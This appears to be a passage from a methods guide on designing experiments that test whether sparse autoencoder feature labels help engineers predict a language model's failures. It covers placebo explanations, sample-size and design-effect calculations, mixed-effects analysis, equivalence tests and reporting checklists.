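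A placebo can also show whether satisfaction ratings reflect usefulness. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes an experiment on when to claim US Social Security benefits, in which people received no explanations, placebo explanations or explanations they could act on. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that people found the placebo explanations as satisfying as the useful ones.

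Lukassen and colleagues made placebos by swapping explanations between cases. Language models judged how far off a forecast of a household's electricity use was likely to be. They were right 45.0% of the time without a written explanation, 47.9% with the real one and 45.8% with one written for a different week.

The same method works for feature labels, with two precautions. If a question about leases comes with labels about shipping, engineers will notice and ignore them, so the researchers should swap labels between questions on similar topics. They should also choose the question that supplies the placebo labels without regard to whether the model got it right, so that the placebo contains no clue to the answer. Even then, a placebo may mislead people and make the real labels look good by comparison, which researchers can detect by comparing both groups with the arm that gets no explanation.

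### Treating the arms equally

Every engineer gets 90 seconds per question and the same training, for example ten practice questions with feedback. If only the label arm received a tutorial on how the model works, any gain in that arm could come from the tutorial rather than the labels.

The researchers draw the test questions at random from the logs, separately for successes and failures. They should also include a separate set of unusual questions, because average results can hide harm. In another of Lukassen and colleagues' experiments, explanations made little difference on ordinary inputs. But with corrupted inputs, the language models recognised 15% of the forecasts as unreliable when given explanations and 30% without them.

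The study also needs a rule for choosing which features to show. If the tool will show engineers the ten most active features, the study should show those ten, including any with bad labels. If the researchers want to draw conclusions about the SAE's labels in general, they should pick ten at random from all the features active on the question. Whoever writes the labels should not know which questions are in the test.

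Excluding participants can undo the random assignment. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) excluded people who scored below 20%, but only from the arms with AI assistance. Removing the worst performers from some arms raises those arms' averages even if the assistance does nothing.

Exclusions can also make the arms differ when the same exclusion rule applies to everyone. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), the three arms with AI support lost 38, 19 and 9 people, and the arm without support lost more. The people who remained may therefore have differed between arms in ability or motivation. The safest approach is to screen people before assigning them to an arm, then analyse everyone in the arm they were assigned to.

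The researchers should preregister all of these rules, along with the main comparison and the statistical model.

### How many people

A power analysis calculates how likely a study is to detect an effect of a given size. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) found that 111 of 126 quantitative user studies of explanations did not report one. For two proportions, Naqvi and colleagues give this formula:

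answers per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For a rise from 60% to 70%:

7.85 × (0.24 + 0.21) / 0.01 ≈ 353

This assumes 353 independent answers per arm. But if each engineer answers 20 questions, the answers are not independent, because some engineers are better at the task than others. The design effect is the factor by which this increases the number of answers needed:

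design effect = 1 + (answers per person − 1) × within-person correlation

The within-person correlation, or intraclass correlation (ICC), measures how alike one person's answers are. If it is 0.1 and each person gives 20 answers, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. Each arm then needs 353 × 2.9 ≈ 1,024 answers, or 52 people.

| Within-person correlation | People per arm, 20 answers each | People per arm, 40 answers each |
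|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52 | 44 |
| 0.2 | 85 | 78 |
| 0.4 | 152 | 147 |

Asking each person twice as many questions only slightly reduces the number of people a study needs, and the reduction shrinks as the correlation between a person's answers rises. The correlation affects the number needed much more, but researchers rarely know it in advance. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) therefore checked that its planned sample of 250 clinicians would be large enough for any correlation from 0.1 to 0.4. Naqvi and colleagues recommend using pilot studies to estimate variability and dropout, but not the size of the effect, which a small pilot cannot measure well.

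The calculation covers one main comparison. If the researchers considered all three comparisons with the label arm equally important, they could divide the 5% significance level by three to limit false positives. That would raise the requirement from 52 people per arm to 69. According to *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, the simple design effect applies to yes-or-no outcomes but assumes groups of equal size, which here means that everyone answers the same number of questions.

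### Why questions are a sample too

The company wants to know whether labels help with the questions its customers will ask, not just those in the test. Labels may help a lot with some questions and not at all with others, so the result depends on which questions the researchers happen to pick for the test.

Suppose the benefit of labels varies between questions with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If every engineer answers the same 20 questions, this variation alone gives the estimated average benefit a standard error of 20/√20 ≈ 4.5 points. Recruiting more engineers would not reduce this error, so even with unlimited engineers, the study would have only about a 61% chance of detecting a 10-point gain.

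With 200 questions, the standard error from this source falls to 20/√200 ≈ 1.4 points. Each engineer still need only answer 20 of them, drawn at random. The remaining uncertainty raises the number of people needed per arm from 52 to about 60, or 240 for all four arms.

*Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* explains that conventional power analysis does not treat the test items as a source of random variation. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, recommend at least 1,600 observations per condition for reaction-time experiments, for example 40 people who each respond to 40 items. That number does not apply to yes-or-no predictions. Researchers can instead simulate the planned study many times with plausible amounts of variation and count how often it detects the effect. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support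 Systems?* used simulation to choose a sample size of 85 people per arm.

The analysis has to allow for both kinds of variation as well. A mixed-effects model does this by giving each person and each question its own term:

log-odds of a correct prediction = average + arm + person + question + (question × arm)

The person term allows for differences in skill, and the question term for differences in difficulty. The last term lets the benefit of labels vary from question to question. Leaving it out would make the result look more certain than it is. The sepsis study used a model of this kind, with terms for the clinician and the patient case.

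### Reading a null result

Suppose engineers score 62% with labels and 60% with test messages, and the difference is not statistically significant. The labels might make no difference, or the study might have been too small to detect their effect. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) recommends an equivalence test to tell these cases apart.

The researchers first choose a range of differences too small to matter, such as −5 to +5 points. They then run two one-sided tests, one for whether the true difference is below +5 and one for whether it is above −5. If both are significant at the 5% level, they can conclude that any difference is too small to matter. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and +5. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends choosing the range in advance, since otherwise researchers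 could choose one that fits the result.

| Difference | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| +8 | +1 to +15 | +2 to +14 | Labels help, but perhaps by too little to matter |
| +3 | +1 to +5 | +1.3 to +4.7 | Labels help, but by too little to matter |
| +1 | −2.6 to +4.6 | −2 to +4 | Any difference is too small to matter |
| +2 | −5 to +9 | −4 to +8 | Inconclusive |

The last row shows roughly what the planned study would give if engineers scored 62% and 60%. Establishing equivalence takes a much larger study. If the true difference were zero, a study would need at least 239 people per arm to have an 80% chance of ruling out a difference of 5 points in either direction, and more after allowing for variation between questions. A company that would be equally interested in learning that labels don't help should plan for the larger study from the start.

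Lukassen and colleagues used a Bayesian version of this check. They treated odds ratios from 0.84 to 1.20 as no practical effect, and required a 95% probability that the true value was in this range. When they compared real explanations with none, the odds ratio was 1.24, with a 95% interval from 0.68 to 2.28. For a typical case with a 45% chance of a correct answer, that interval runs from a fall to about 36% to a rise to about 65%. The experiment therefore found no evidence that explanations helped, but it did not show that they don't help.

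Even a convincing null result could mean that the engineers ignored the labels, as Sheshadri and colleagues' AI auditor often ignored one of its tools. To check, the researchers can record how long each engineer has the labels on screen and ask the engineer afterwards to recall a few of them. They should not drop the engineers who ignored the labels from the analysis, because those who read them may be more careful in general. If most engineers ignored the labels, the study still measures the effect of offering them but provides little evidence about the effect of reading them.

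The task may also have been impossible, or so easy that nothing could improve performance. *Explanations are a Means to an End* proposes calculating the best score that anyone could achieve with the available information:

room for improvement = best accuracy using the information − best accuracy by always giving the same answer

Researchers can estimate the best performance an ideal reader could achieve from the question and the model's output by training a classifier on some of the questions and testing it on others. An explanation computed from the same question and output cannot raise this maximum, because an ideal reader could already work out everything in it. It can only help people get closer to the maximum. Researchers can see how far people fall short by asking a few of them to do the task without explanations.

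For the beer and book reviews in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, this analysis showed that nearly all the explanations contained almost no useful information beyond what people's own judgements reflected. Researchers who had done the analysis before the experiment could have predicted that the explanations would not help.

The analysis can also show that people fail to use information they have. In another test, a language model standing in for a person used SAE features to judge whether a model had learned from toxic comments. Three features contained nearly all the useful information, but the stand-in's accuracy rose by only 2 points with three features and 4 points with five. Here, training people to use the features might help more than finding better ones.

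A classifier's success at predicting a model's failures doesn't show that people can predict them. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) tested GPT-2 Small on the indirect object task. The activation of a single SAE feature predicted the model's failures with an AUC of 0.839, and a classifier using the raw activations reached 0.929. The result suggests that a company that only wants to flag likely failures should try a classifier before showing labels to engineers.

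To check that people can do the task, the researchers can tell a small extra group why the model fails on each question. They choose questions where editing the text has already revealed the cause, such as a contract that gives two conflicting dates. If this group still scores about 60%, the problem is probably the instructions, the time limit or the screen, and a null result for labels would be weak evidence that labels don't help.

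### What to report

Readers need enough detail to judge both the labels and the experiment. For autointerpretability scores, van der Ben and colleagues propose a minimum checklist and a stability check, and *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* recommends four checks on how researchers construct the test. The list below combines these recommendations and adds what to report about the experiment with engineers.

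| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Text | The name, size and type of the text collection |
| Examples | How many active passages the explainer and scorer saw, and how the researchers chose them |
| Draws | How many independent random draws; a single draw is a limitation |
| Models | The explainer and the scorer, with versions |
| Stability | The ICC across draws, or how far the lists of top features overlap |
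| Shortcuts | The best score from a rule that ignores the label, and the score with shuffled labels |
| Passages | Whether the researchers cut them at random positions and kept the marker that opens a text |
| Marks, for fuzzing | Whether active and inactive passages follow the same pattern of marks |
| Simulation scores | How much comes from predictions within passages |
| Question | Users, task, outcome, main comparison and smallest difference that matters |
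| Arms | What each group saw, its training and its time limit |
| Sampling | How the researchers chose people, questions and features |
| Sample size | The calculation, with the correlations it assumes |
| Exclusions | The number in each arm, with reasons |
| Results | Accuracy on successes and failures in each arm, with confidence intervals |

Van der Ben and colleagues' checklist includes the explainer but not the scorer, although changing the scorer can change the scores. To check stability, they recommend repeating the test with new random draws. Scores pass if the ICC is at least 0.5 and the overlap between lists of top features is at least twice what chance would produce. They measure overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

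The overlap threshold is low. For lists of ten drawn from 240 features, a single shared feature gives an overlap of 1/19 ≈ 0.053, more than twice the chance value of about 0.022. A method could therefore pass even if nine of its ten best features changed. Reporting the number of shared features would be more informative than reporting a pass.

Simulation scores need this check because a scorer can get credit for predicting which passages are active without predicting which tokens are. In Chen's test on new passages, 0.285 of Jev's score of 0.331 came from predictions within passages. But on neurons from OpenAI's data, Jev beat GPT-4 by 0.037, and only 0.010 of that lead came from predictions within passages.

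Leaving out the opening marker can invalidate the data. When Chen recalculated activations for stored passages without the marker, their median correlation with Neuronpedia's values was 0.08, compared with 0.98 when the marker was included.

Some papers also leave out basic details about their participants. Suh and colleagues found 128 papers that included a test with people, and 13 of them did not report how many took part.

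### Costs and cheaper substitutes

Studies with the general public can be cheap. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* needed 548 people for five arms, recruited 800 to allow for exclusions and kept 628. Paying the 800 an average of $2.70 each cost about $2,200. A study with engineers costs far more, at $24,000 if each of the 240 needs an hour, including training, at $100 an hour. Keeping only the label and test-message arms would halve this, but the researchers could no longer tell whether a gain came from what the labels said.

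A simulation can help researchers decide whether a study with real users is worth running. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) trains an algorithm to do the user's task from the same information, with and without explanations, and compares its performance with people's. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) applied this to fraud detection. None of three kinds of explanation helped the algorithm, and an earlier user study had also found no benefit. Running the simulation first could have saved money by showing the researchers that they needed better explanations to test.

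However, a simulation that never found a benefit would also have matched that study's result. To validate a simulation, researchers also need cases where explanations helped people and the simulation predicted that they would. A simulation may also miss benefits for people, since explanations can help by making information easier for a person to use.

Language models are another cheap substitute for human participants. *ConSim* (2025) uses them to compare explanations on a large scale, but describes the results as an approximation that can motivate studies with people, not replace them. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reviews attempts to validate such substitutes, some of which test whether people can tell a model's writing from a person's. A model could pass that test and still respond to explanations differently from an engineer.

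Medical researchers face a similar choice when they decide whether to measure a surrogate, such as blood pressure, or wait to see who has a stroke. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* lists criteria that the statistician Prentice proposed in 1989 for when a surrogate is valid. Two of them are that the surrogate must affect the true outcome and that this effect must be the same whichever treatment a patient receives. The guideline describes the criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use.

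For feature labels, the second criterion would mean that raising the detection score from 0.7 to 0.8 helps engineers by the same amount no matter how researchers raised it. This could easily be false. A better explainer might raise the score by describing features more accurately, but a different prompt might raise it by making labels list common words from the passages, which might not help engineers at all.

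The planned study can provide a first test of the detection score. The researchers write two labels for each feature, one with a higher score than the other, and randomly choose which one each engineer sees for each question. If engineers predict better with the higher-scoring labels, the score has some value as a substitute for testing labels on people. Detecting a difference between the two sets of labels would probably take more engineers than detecting the effect of having labels at all.

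If several such studies found that higher scores reliably meant better predictions, the company could use the score alone to choose between similar explainers for the same engineers and task. It would need a new study with people before relying on the score for a different kind of explanation, such as free-text descriptions of activations, or a different task, such as finding the cause of a failure.
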